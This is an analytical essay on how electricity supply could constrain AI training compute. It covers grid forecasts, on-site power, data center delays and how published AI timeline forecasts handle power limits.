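# What an electricity bottleneck would mean for AI timelines, takeoff and safety strategy

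## How electricity, chips and software combine into AI capability

Companies train leading AI systems by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, which need electricity. When OpenAI trained its first GPT language model in 2018, the hardware drew about 600 watts, less than a kettle. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the hardware behind Grok 3, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, drew about 110 megawatts. If demand keeps growing at this pace, it may exceed what power plants and grids can deliver. Electricity would then be the binding constraint on AI, meaning that the shortage of electricity would set the pace and more chips would not help.

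How much a power shortage would slow AI depends on how electricity becomes capability. Electricity runs chips, which perform calculations, called compute. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. Software determines how capable a model developers can get from a given amount of compute. Chips and software both improve from year to year, so AI would keep improving even if its power supply stopped growing.

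### Watts, watt-hours and gigawatt sites

A watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second. A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and a site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours. AI developers are usually limited by power, measured in watts, rather than by total energy. A developer with a 500-megawatt grid connection cannot run chips that draw a gigawatt, however much energy it is willing to buy.

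Published figures for AI sites mostly give peak capacity, which exceeds average use. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, reports that all US data centers together consumed 176 terawatt-hours in 2023. That is an average of about 20 GW, which is less than the rated capacity of their equipment.

A one-gigawatt data center needs enough power for roughly a million US homes and takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the site Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 GW of capacity and cost about $35 billion. AI chips use only about 40% of the power at such sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The rest powers networking, cooling and other server components, or is lost.

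Training uses only part of the power that goes to AI computing. Developers also run experiments, to find out which ideas work, and inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI estimates that the three uses currently take roughly equal shares of AI power. It also estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, attribute only about a tenth of the $5 billion to the final runs that produced released models. They found shares of 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

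This division gives a developer some flexibility when power runs short, because it can move chips between customers and research. It also makes the size of the latest training run a poor measure of the developer's effort. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, yet Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

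### The power-compute identity

For a single training run, one equation ties the quantities together:

power = compute ÷ (energy efficiency × length of run)

Dividing compute by operations per joule gives the energy used in joules, and dividing that energy by the time in seconds gives average power in watts. The operations-per-joule figure must reflect the whole site under real conditions, including cooling and idle chips, rather than the chip's specification sheet.

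Two training runs illustrate the equation. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 19 megawatts, on Epoch AI's figures, over a reported 90 to 100 days, or about 130 billion operations per joule. Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 110 megawatts over perhaps 120 days, or about 310 billion per joule. Compute rose 17-fold between the two, while power rose a little under sixfold. Better efficiency (2.3 times) and a longer run (1.3 times) account for the rest of the increase.

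The same division works for growth rates. EPRI calculates that if training compute grows 4x a year while runs get 26% longer and chips become 40% more efficient, power demand grows 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27x a year. The measured trend is about 2.2x. The forecast of 4 to 16 GW for the largest single run in 2030 assumes growth of 2.2x to 2.9x a year. The upper end is above the trend because EPRI expects run lengths to grow more slowly than before.

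Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year and power by a factor of 2.2. Dividing the first rate by the second leaves a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. So if power stopped growing, training compute could still roughly double every year on past trends.

That doubling would not last, because part of it comes from longer runs. Epoch AI analyses the choice facing a developer with a deadline, who can start now and train for longer or wait and train on better hardware. If the run is too long, a rival who starts later with newer chips and methods finishes on the same day with a better model. EPRI cites a 2022 estimate of 14 to 15 months for this limit. Epoch AI has since put it at about nine months, which frontier runs would reach around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). In practice runs rarely exceed six months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale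 Model Training*. Stretching a 100-day run to nine months gives a one-time 2.7-fold increase in compute. The old growth rate would give the same increase in less than nine months. A freeze might loosen the limit somewhat, since a rival who waits gains less when nobody's clusters are growing, but some limit would remain because a run has to end to produce a finished model.

The remaining factor is chip efficiency, which has improved by 26% to 40% a year, depending on which chips one counts. Data on whole sites are consistent with the upper figure. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for power at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. Power has therefore grown 2.3 times a year and computing capacity 3.3 times, which implies that capacity per unit of power has grown about 1.4 times, or 40%, a year.

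A developer gets this gain only by replacing old chips with new ones, so chip makers would still have plenty of customers during a power freeze. Nvidia's B200 does about 62% more computing per watt than the H100, which came out two years earlier. When power is plentiful, a more efficient chip reduces the electricity a planned run needs. EPRI points out that once power is the limit, the same chip may increase the run's compute instead. A few one-time gains could add to the trend. Training in 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit could at most double efficiency. Better engineering could also help somewhat, since training runs typically achieve only 30% to 40% of their chips' theoretical output.

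### What one gigawatt can train

Chips differ so much that analysts convert them into a standard unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the quantity of chips that matches the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projected that a data center in 2026 would need about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling and all other overhead.

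One gigawatt can power about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at 0.7 kilowatts each. At 40% utilization, they perform 5.7 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP over a 100-day run.

As of mid-2026, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. One gigawatt for a hundred days would power ten runs of that size, or more than 200 the size of GPT-4's. Developers disclose little about newer models, some of which may well have used more compute.

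The figure of 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent is a forecast, and some existing fleets use considerably more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives OpenAI 1.9 GW and about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. New Carlisle has about 700,000 on 1.1 GW, or 1.6 kilowatts each. Colossus 2, the xAI site in Memphis that Epoch AI lists as the largest in the world, holds an estimated 1.5 million. The largest sites are only approaching a gigawatt, so its chip count is consistent with 0.7 kilowatts each or slightly less. The 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP figure therefore applies to a new, well-run site that uses all its chips for one model. A gigawatt of older or less efficient equipment would yield 2 to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

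### Effective compute and the pace of software

Growth in compute alone understates AI progress because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a unit of compute yields with the methods known at the time. Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, the usual proxy for capability. If a developer trains a model with four times last year's compute and methods three times as efficient, effective compute has grown twelvefold, meaning that last year's methods would have needed twelve times last year's compute to match the new model.

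The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is much less certain than that of power or chips. Estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold per year, mostly because they hold different things constant.

The figure of about 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), whose work EPRI uses. They studied about a decade of language models and estimated how much less training compute a later model needed to predict text equally well. Another estimate, of about 6 times a year, compares models with the same overall performance on many benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as coding and mathematics. Benchmark scores also reflect improvements in the training that follows text prediction, so one would expect a higher estimate.

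Estimates of 16 to 60 times a year describe catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing frontier model falls once somebody has built it. Denain and Wu list several advantages that followers have over the leader, including published ideas, rumours, the chance to train on the leader's outputs, and knowing that the thing is possible. A catch-up rate helps predict how soon a capability spreads, but it doesn't measure how fast the frontier itself moves. Neither does the fall in the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance, which Epoch AI puts anywhere between 9 and 900 times a year. For the frontier, 3 times a year is the cautious figure and 6 is a reasonable high one.

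### Slower growth, a freeze and a cut

"Power cap" can mean any limit on the electricity available for AI computing, so people arguing about its effects misunderstand each other when one is thinking of a slowdown and another of a shutdown.

Under slower growth, new power still arrives every year, but less than developers would use. All developers can still expand, and a leading one can keep its old pace for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of that compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the leaders keep growing faster than the rest, they will have little share left to gain within a few years. Epoch AI observes that their growth will then depend on how fast the total grows.

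Under a freeze, total power stops growing. Compute then grows only as fast as owners replace their chips with more efficient ones, and a developer can get more power only by taking it from someone else.

A cut in the power supply shuts down machines that already exist. Owners would presumably turn off their least efficient chips first, so losing half the power would remove less than half the compute. A company would keep its trained models, which are stored as files, and its researchers' knowledge. But the remaining chips would not be enough to serve the same customers, run the same experiments and train the same next model, so the company would have to scale back some of this work immediately. If the power supply grew more slowly or stopped growing, companies would have time to plan.

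The table gives rough estimates of this. It assumes that training runs have stopped getting longer, that chip efficiency improves 40% a year, and that the cut halves compute and is followed by a freeze.

| Power available for AI | Growth of training compute | Years to 100 times the effective compute, if algorithms improve 3 times a year | The same, if 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.2 times a year (past trend) | 3.1 times a year | 2.1 | 1.6 |
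| Grows 1.5 times a year (slower growth) | 2.1 times a year | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Stays constant (freeze) | 1.4 times a year | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Halves, then stays constant (cut) | Halves, then 1.4 times a year | 3.7 | 2.5 |

On these numbers, a freeze delays a hundredfold gain by about 14 months if algorithms improve threefold a year, and by about 7 months if they improve sixfold. The delay depends as much on the disputed rate of software progress as on the severity of the cap.

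The row for the cut may understate its effect. Halving compute adds only a few months compared with freezing it, because the calculation assumes that algorithms improve at their usual rate regardless of hardware. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use the same chips. Whether algorithmic gains depend on the scale of those experiments is an open question. If they do, all the capped rows are too optimistic, and the row for the cut is the furthest off because a cut immediately reduces the compute available for experiments.

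## The American power supply from 2026 to 2030: how tight the limit is

Most of the world's largest AI sites are in the United States, so the severity of a power cap depends largely on how fast American developers can find electricity. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips, data centers and power plants, published a forecast called *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026). It estimates how much power new data centers will need, how much firm supply the grid will gain, and how much spare capacity the grid has now.

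### The SemiAnalysis grid model

SemiAnalysis bases its demand forecast on individual construction sites and expected chip deliveries. In the forecast, new American data centers add 21 GW of demand in 2026, rising to 84 GW in 2030. These are presumably yearly additions, since SemiAnalysis also expects the market for on-site generating equipment to pass 50 GW a year by 2029. If the additions grow by the same percentage each year, they would total about 235 GW over the five years. Data centers drew 31 GW in 2025, or 4.1% of peak summer demand, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). That implies a national peak of about 750 GW, which the added demand would raise by almost a third.

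The supply estimate is based on tracking 40,000 generators and predicting when each planned plant will start. New gas plants are expected to add less than 10 GW a year in 2026 and 2027, because too few are far enough along in construction. Solar farms and batteries each add more than 20 GW a year. That makes roughly 50 GW of new rated capacity a year, but only about 15 GW of it is accredited capacity, the part of a plant's rated output that grid operators rely on at times of greatest need. The accredited amount added each year rises to 20 GW or more by the end of the decade. New factories and other customers need some of it too.

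Solar gets little credit because solar farms all produce during the same hours. Once a region has many of them, the risk of a shortage moves to the evening, when one more farm contributes almost nothing. Each added battery also contributes less than the last. A four-hour battery can cover a four-hour shortage, but once a region has enough of them, the remaining risk comes from longer shortages.

PJM, which runs the grid across much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year. It counts their offers in accredited megawatts, which can be far below a plant's rated output. The auction for 2027/2028 secured about 134.5 GW, about 6.5 GW less than PJM needed to meet its target. That leaves a reserve margin of 14.4% instead of 20%. If PJM counted solar at 10% of rated output (an illustrative figure), filling the gap with solar alone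 would take panels rated at 65 GW.

Spare capacity, or headroom, follows from a subtraction:

headroom = accredited supply − peak demand − required reserves

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that national headroom is already close to zero and will turn negative by 2027. In January, Samantha Dart of Goldman Sachs gave a later date, saying that almost all US grids would lack critical spare capacity by 2030 (Bloomberg, *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030*, 2026).

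Negative headroom means that an operator can't promise power to another large customer in the worst hours of the year without cutting into its reserves. It doesn't mean that the lights go out or that data centers stop growing. Most other hours have electricity to spare. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues accept that data centers could free up tens of gigawatts by cutting their use for a limited number of hours a year, though they expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow this down. Works in Progress likewise attributes the problem to grid connections rather than a shortage of energy. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

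New demand exceeds new supply by at least 6 GW in 2026 and more than 60 GW in 2030, and developers must find that power elsewhere. SemiAnalysis expects on-site generation to fill the gap and to power well over half of new American data centers from 2028.

### Paying to avoid the grid

Developers can afford to build their own power plants because electricity is a small part of an AI data center's cost. In a December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Anson Ho and colleagues argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

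A rough calculation supports them. A one-gigawatt site running all year would spend $0.7 billion on electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, about what American industry pays. At New Carlisle's cost of about $32 billion per gigawatt, spread over five years, the site would cost another $6.4 billion a year. Tripling the electricity price would raise the total annual cost by about 20%.

*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) makes the same case from revenue. It estimates that an on-site plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, and that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion per gigawatt a year. Revenue would then match the plant's cost in about 20 days. The revenue figure is a best case, and SemiAnalysis's own June article gave a figure in the tens of billions. But even if a gigawatt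 earned $20 billion a year and only a third of the site served customers, revenue would match the plant's cost in nine months.

AI companies have also become less demanding about reliability, which makes on-site power cheaper. Meta aims for 99% uptime at many of its own AI data centers and has no backup generators there. Some sites combine on-site power with a small grid connection. Texas rules that took effect in July 2026 could allow a 1,000-megawatt data center to connect on condition that it never draws more than, say, 100 megawatts from the grid.

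By September, Holbrook and colleagues had counted 75 GW of firm equipment orders for on-site AI power, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. Far less capacity is running, and they expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of American computing equipment by the end of 2026. They expect that amount to at least double each year for several years. Exact doubling would give 12 GW by the end of 2028 and 48 GW by the end of 2030. The June article's title raised the prospect of more than 40 GW by 2028, which would require the total to nearly quadruple two years in a row.

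Financing and engineering both contribute to the gap between orders and working plants. Lenders want a customer with a long contract, customers want a credible schedule, and a developer can't offer a schedule before paying deposits on equipment. A plant without a grid connection also has to absorb every swing in the computers' demand. At Colossus 1, xAI's first site in Memphis, power use jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. Such swings wear out turbine shafts, and xAI installed 150 megawatts of batteries to smooth the demand.

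Air permits can also delay gas plants. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year requires a federal review that can add years to the project. Even with good pollution controls, a plant reaches that threshold at around 260 megawatts.

### Project Jupiter

Oracle ran into this rule at Project Jupiter, a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that it is developing for OpenAI. SemiAnalysis has followed the project through regulatory filings, in work by Holbrook and colleagues and in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

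In November 2025 the developer applied for permits for two gas plants, proposing to cap each plant's emissions just under the 250-ton threshold. The eastern plant could emit 521 tons a year, but the developer promised to limit it to 248.9. State officials considered that margin too thin to enforce, so the developer lowered both caps to 245 tons. The state received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a hearing. On April 27, 2026, the developer withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 37 tons a year.

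Fuel cells still need gas, and the campus had no pipeline. Transwestern, a pipeline company, had a contract to open one by August 15, 2026. In March, New Mexico's State Land Office refused to let the route cross state land. In April, staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) objected that a historic-preservation approval was missing, and in May FERC opened a full review. Oracle then issued a force majeure notice, which seeks protection from contract penalties caused by events outside a company's control. The Week's *Data centers*, quoting the trade publication Utility Dive, attributes the notice to state regulators blocking the pipeline. According to the filings, however, the state had blocked one route, and the federal review was still open.

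The switch to fuel cells didn't settle the air permit either. In August the state's Supreme Court halted the permit proceeding, three months before the November 23 deadline for a decision.

The campus was originally scheduled to operate by late 2026. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated that first power would come in 2029. In September, after Transwestern had proposed a new opening date and FERC had begun to move unusually fast, Holbrook and colleagues at the same firm expected first gas in April or May 2027 and the full 2.45 GW in mid-2028. The firm's estimates had shifted by about two years in three months. Oracle couldn't buy a right of way across state land, even though it could pay for a new power system.

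### How many projects are late

In spring 2026 many news outlets reported that half of the American data centers planned for that year faced delay or cancellation. The number came from the research company Sightline Climate (2026), which had predicted only that 30% to 50% of the *global* capacity due in 2026 would be delayed past the end of the year. TechSpot (2026), for example, described this as a share of American data centers that would be "delayed or canceled". Latitude Media (2026) reports that Sightline had found only nine cancellations in a database of 777 large projects.

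Sightline compared data centers' announced opening dates with their construction progress. Of at least 16 GW of data center capacity due in 2026, about 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW had shown no progress beyond an announcement. Since building takes 12 to 18 months, much of that 11 GW couldn't open on time. In 2025, 26% of expected capacity was late. Even if half of the 16 GW slipped, the remaining 8 GW would exceed the nearly 6 GW that opened in 2025, which was a record according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

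Goldman Sachs used facility-level data that combine permits, company announcements and satellite images. In the past, about 72% of data centers scheduled for the next four quarters opened on time. Goldman Sachs assumes future delays will be worse, with about 60% of capacity opening on time over one year and about 50% over two. It still forecasts that American capacity additions will rise from 8.5 GW in 2025 to 13.6 GW in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027, apparently after discounting for delays.

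Knuhtsen and colleagues reject the delay headlines altogether. Using satellite images and local filings to track individual buildings, they found that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. They think Sightline's list is full of speculative projects that nobody should have expected in 2026. By April 2026, developers in Texas had asked to connect more than 410 GW of large loads, while the state's record peak demand is about 85 GW. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its end-of-2026 forecast for the largest cloud companies' own North American sites by only about 1%, which shows that the forecast is stable but is weaker evidence than a record of correct forecasts.

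Much of this disagreement is about which projects to count. If developers announce three sites for every one they intend to build, most announcements will fail even if construction reaches a record. For a power cap, the number of gigawatts that open matters more than the share that is delayed, and all three organisations expect growth in 2026. The outlook for 2027 is much less certain. Only about 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW announced for that year was under construction in spring 2026, according to Sightline figures in CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026). Reaching Goldman's 36.3 GW would require a lot of construction that Sightline hadn't seen, or much faster building than usual.

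### Whether power already sets the pace

Some industry leaders say power is already the main limit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described AI as a power-limited industry. OpenAI's Sam Altman answered "Electrons" when an interviewer asked what would most speed up the supply of compute, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*.

If they are right, unused chips should be piling up or chip purchases should be slowing. Direct evidence of idle equipment is thin. *The Real AI Bottleneck* relays a Bloomberg report that two completed data centers in Silicon Valley stood idle because they lacked transformers. The Week quotes a Wall Street Journal column that called it curious that chipmakers weren't sounding the alarm.

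Sales of AI chips show no clear slowdown. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth had been about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and Nvidia's H100 set off a rush of orders. An Epoch AI estimate from January, summarised in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, gave a doubling time of seven months, but it covered the period since 2022 and so included the 2023 surge. The move from seven months to nine is therefore poor evidence that power has begun to slow AI. Epoch AI did find signs of further slowing since 2024, but they weren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing capacity of the Google AI chips shipped by their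 supplier, Broadcom, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Sales figures count chips in warehouses the same as chips in use, which is a serious weakness here. A rough check is to compare the power the chips need with the data-center capacity being built. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. Computing capacity roughly tripled during that year. If capacity per watt improved by 40%, the power needed rose by about 16 GW. Goldman Sachs counts only 8.5 GW of new data-center capacity in the United States in 2025. Data centers in other countries and older buildings refitted for AI may account for the difference, and Epoch AI's estimate uses rated power rather than actual use. These figures are therefore consistent with some chips sitting idle, but they don't establish that any are.

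Power could also limit growth without causing a visible slowdown. For example, sales might have tripled each year if every buyer had been sure of a grid connection. The data rule out little more than a severe global shortage up to autumn 2026.

Memory chips and money, rather than electricity, could limit how fast AI computing grows. AI processors need large amounts of fast memory, which only a few companies make, and AI companies are spending billions to secure it. Chris Bryant of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week, warns that these buyers may end up with more chips than their working data centers can use. Their spending suggests that they expect to find enough power, though they could be wrong.

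Later in the decade, finance looks like the more serious alternative to electricity as the main limit. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, building the 235 GW that SemiAnalysis forecasts for America would take about $7.5 trillion by 2030. That alone would use nearly all of the roughly $7.6 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects to be invested in AI chips, data centers and power from 2026 to 2031. Fortune (2026) reports that five large technology companies have already committed $969 billion and have begun to issue bonds because their spending exceeds their free cash flow. If investors stopped lending at this pace, many planned data centers would not be built, and electricity demand would fall short of the forecasts.

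### How large a power cap is plausible

AI power can't keep growing at its recent rate until 2030. Growing 2.2-fold each year, it would rise from 30 GW in late 2025 to more than 1,500 GW by the end of 2030, about twice the peak demand of the United States. The table compares slower growth paths for American AI power, assuming that 20 of the 30 GW were in the United States and that accredited capacity additions rise from 15 GW in 2026 to 20 GW in 2030.

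| What happens from 2026 to 2030 | US AI power at the end of 2030 | Average growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI gets half of new accredited grid capacity and no on-site power | about 65 GW | 1.3 times a year |
| AI gets all new accredited grid capacity and no on-site power | about 105 GW | 1.4 times a year |
| The same, plus on-site power that doubles yearly from 3 GW in 2026 | about 155 GW | 1.5 times a year |
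| Developers meet the full demand forecast of Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | about 255 GW | 1.7 times a year |

These are rough figures. The last row treats all new data-center demand as AI, and every row leaves out flexible data centers, which could use more of the existing grid. A separate forecast by 451 Research, part of S&P Global, is close to the grid-only rows. It has utility power for American data centers rising from 75.8 GW in 2026 to 134.4 GW in 2030, or about 15 GW a year, according to MishTalk's *How Much Additional Power Will Data Centers Need by 2035?*

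The power limit would therefore plausibly slow the growth of American AI power to between 1.3 and 1.7 times a year on average. It would tighten gradually, because the same number of new gigawatts is a smaller percentage of a larger total. Adding 21 GW in 2026 would double American AI power, while adding even 84 GW in 2030 would raise it by only about half. Developers could grow faster by building abroad. None of these forecasts includes a freeze, which would require something they leave out, such as a legal ban on new sites or a collapse in investment.

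## How published AI forecasts treat electricity

Slower growth in the electricity available for AI should change the expected date of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) only if forecasts haven't already allowed for it. Some have, often without mentioning electricity. Others estimate how many chips companies will buy, calculate how much power those chips would need, and check whether supplying it looks possible.

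### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the limit

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) treats power as a limit. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year. To assess whether physical limits would stop that growth before 2030, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run possible given the available power, chips and training data, as well as latency, the unavoidable delays within a run that limit how fast it can finish.

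Epoch AI based its demand estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the full set needed up to 27 megawatts. If the trend continued, a training run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times as much compute as Llama. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double their output, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

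Epoch AI estimated that all US data centers had a combined capacity of about 40 GW and expected this to reach 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary cloud and internet services would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest developer might hold a third of the AI capacity and devote 80% of its share to one training run, which gives 8 GW. A run that large would have to link several sites, since Epoch AI expected single campuses to reach 1 to 5 GW. Allowing for uncertainty about growth rates, Epoch AI estimated that a linked run could use 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

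Epoch AI concluded that power would probably run short first, but that training runs could keep growing on trend until the end of the decade. Runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP were likely to be feasible by 2030, which would exceed GPT-4 in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. Chip production would allow runs of about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and latency would allow at least 3 × 10³⁰.

### Power as a result of the chip forecast

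Epoch AI, working with EPRI, forecast that the largest training run in 2030 would demand 4 to 16 GW of power. EPRI notes that the forecast leaves out supply constraints, and doubts whether 10 GW runs will be feasible by 2030, even if developers spread them over several regions. The upper end depends on developers responding to a limit on run length by using more chips at once. Epoch AI acknowledges that they might accept slower compute growth instead, which would reduce power demand.

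In AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Dean started its compute forecast with the factories that package chips and make their memory, which he expected to limit growth in chip output to 1.65 times a year. Better chip designs would add a factor of 1.35, so the world's AI compute would grow about 2.25 times a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027.

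Dean estimated the number of chips first, then multiplied it by watts per chip to get power demand. AI data centers would need 15 GW worldwide in 2025, 29 GW in 2026 and 62 GW in 2027, with about 50 GW of that 62 GW in the United States. The leading company would use about 10 GW. The scenario's count of AI workers comes from the same stock of chips. No step in the calculation allows a shortage of electricity to reduce the number of chips in use.

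Dean checks the result against total American generating capacity, of which 50 GW would be about 3.5%. Existing plants already have customers, so a better test is how much capacity the grid can add. If the United States had 20 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, and AI took all the accredited capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the grid to gain in the next two years, the total would be just over 50 GW. Dean's figure is possible, but it leaves almost no new firm grid supply for anyone else unless developers build on-site plants or agree to cut their use at peak times.

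The forecast includes a slowdown after 2027, when Dean expects a shortage of chip-making capacity to reduce growth in chip output to about 1.25x a year. The scenario has already reached superintelligence by then, so the slowdown doesn't affect its dates.

### Why larger projects take longer

In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow even if no single input ran out, because larger projects take longer to build and investors want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for a much larger one.

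Because returns are uncertain, Epoch AI expects investors to expand in steps of perhaps tenfold and to decide after each step whether to continue. GATE, its economic model of AI development, implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result that Epoch AI itself calls dubious. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

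How long each step takes depends on the lead time, which Epoch AI counts from planning a model to deploying it. It estimated lead times at different scales of investment:

| Developer's investment in compute | What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1 to 2 years |
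| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

A ten-thousandfold increase, from $30 million to $300 billion, adds four to five years, or roughly one year for each factor of ten.

Epoch AI then applied this rule to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI put the date at around 2035.

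The five-year delay is larger than the rule seems to imply. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, which is less than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each gives a delay of under two years. Epoch AI says that delays accumulate but doesn't show the calculation. It may be assuming that investors wait out the whole lead time at every step, which would take two to three years on the way to $150 billion and then three to four on the way to a trillion, or about five years in total at the low end.

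Developers don't currently wait like that. They have ordered far more on-site generating equipment than they have running. The yearly increase is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the article, Epoch AI estimates eight months per factor of ten and calls four months plausible. If the delay shrank in proportion, four months per factor of ten would delay the trillion-dollar cluster by less than two years.

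Construction since then has been somewhat faster than the argument implies. Epoch AI cited Hyperion, a Meta campus of more than 1.5 GW, as an example of a long lead time because it was due in late 2029 or 2030, but now expects it to be complete in 2028. Epoch AI (2025) reported in November that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less. Project Jupiter, however, has been delayed.

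Electricity accounts for only part of these lead times. Power plants matter most at investments of tens of billions of dollars, and above that chip factories take longer, so plentiful power would not restore the old growth rate. The delayed path also slows growth about as much as a plausible power limit would. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion in ten years means growing about 1.5 times a year. If the cost of a gigawatt of data center stays the same, power use grows at that rate too, which is in the middle of the plausible American range of 1.3 to 1.7 times a year. Anyone who accepts Epoch AI's 2035 date and then adds a separate delay for electricity is therefore counting much of the same slowdown twice.

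The argument applies to a developer's total compute. Epoch AI thought training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another one or two years if developers gave them a larger share of that compute, but this would leave less for experiments and customers.

### Forecasts of AI's share of American electricity

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists for a panel called LEAP. The median expert predicted that training and running AI would use 7% of American electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040. The panel's forecasts of AI capabilities were more cautious than those of the heads of AI companies.

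Seven percent would mean slow growth by the standards of the past few years. American power plants produced 477 GW on average in 2023, and 7% of that is 33 GW. If AI sites use 60% of their rated capacity on average, they would need about 55 GW of capacity, up from roughly 20 GW at the end of 2025. Capacity would therefore grow by a factor of about 1.2 each year. The 55 GW is also less than the 65 GW that AI would have if it received half of the grid's new accredited capacity and built no generation on site.

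If current use is lower, growth would have to be somewhat faster. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware* reports that the research company Gartner expects dedicated AI data centers in the United States to use about 68 terawatt-hours in 2026. That is about 1.6% of the country's electricity, and that share would have to grow 1.4-fold each year to reach 7% by 2030.

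Energy analysts forecast similar shares. Marshall (2026), in *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, reports an EPRI forecast that all data centers, including those that do no AI work, will use 9% to 17% of US electricity in 2030. Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* reports that BNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm, forecasts 12% for 2030 and expects AI to account for nearly half of data-center capacity by 2035.

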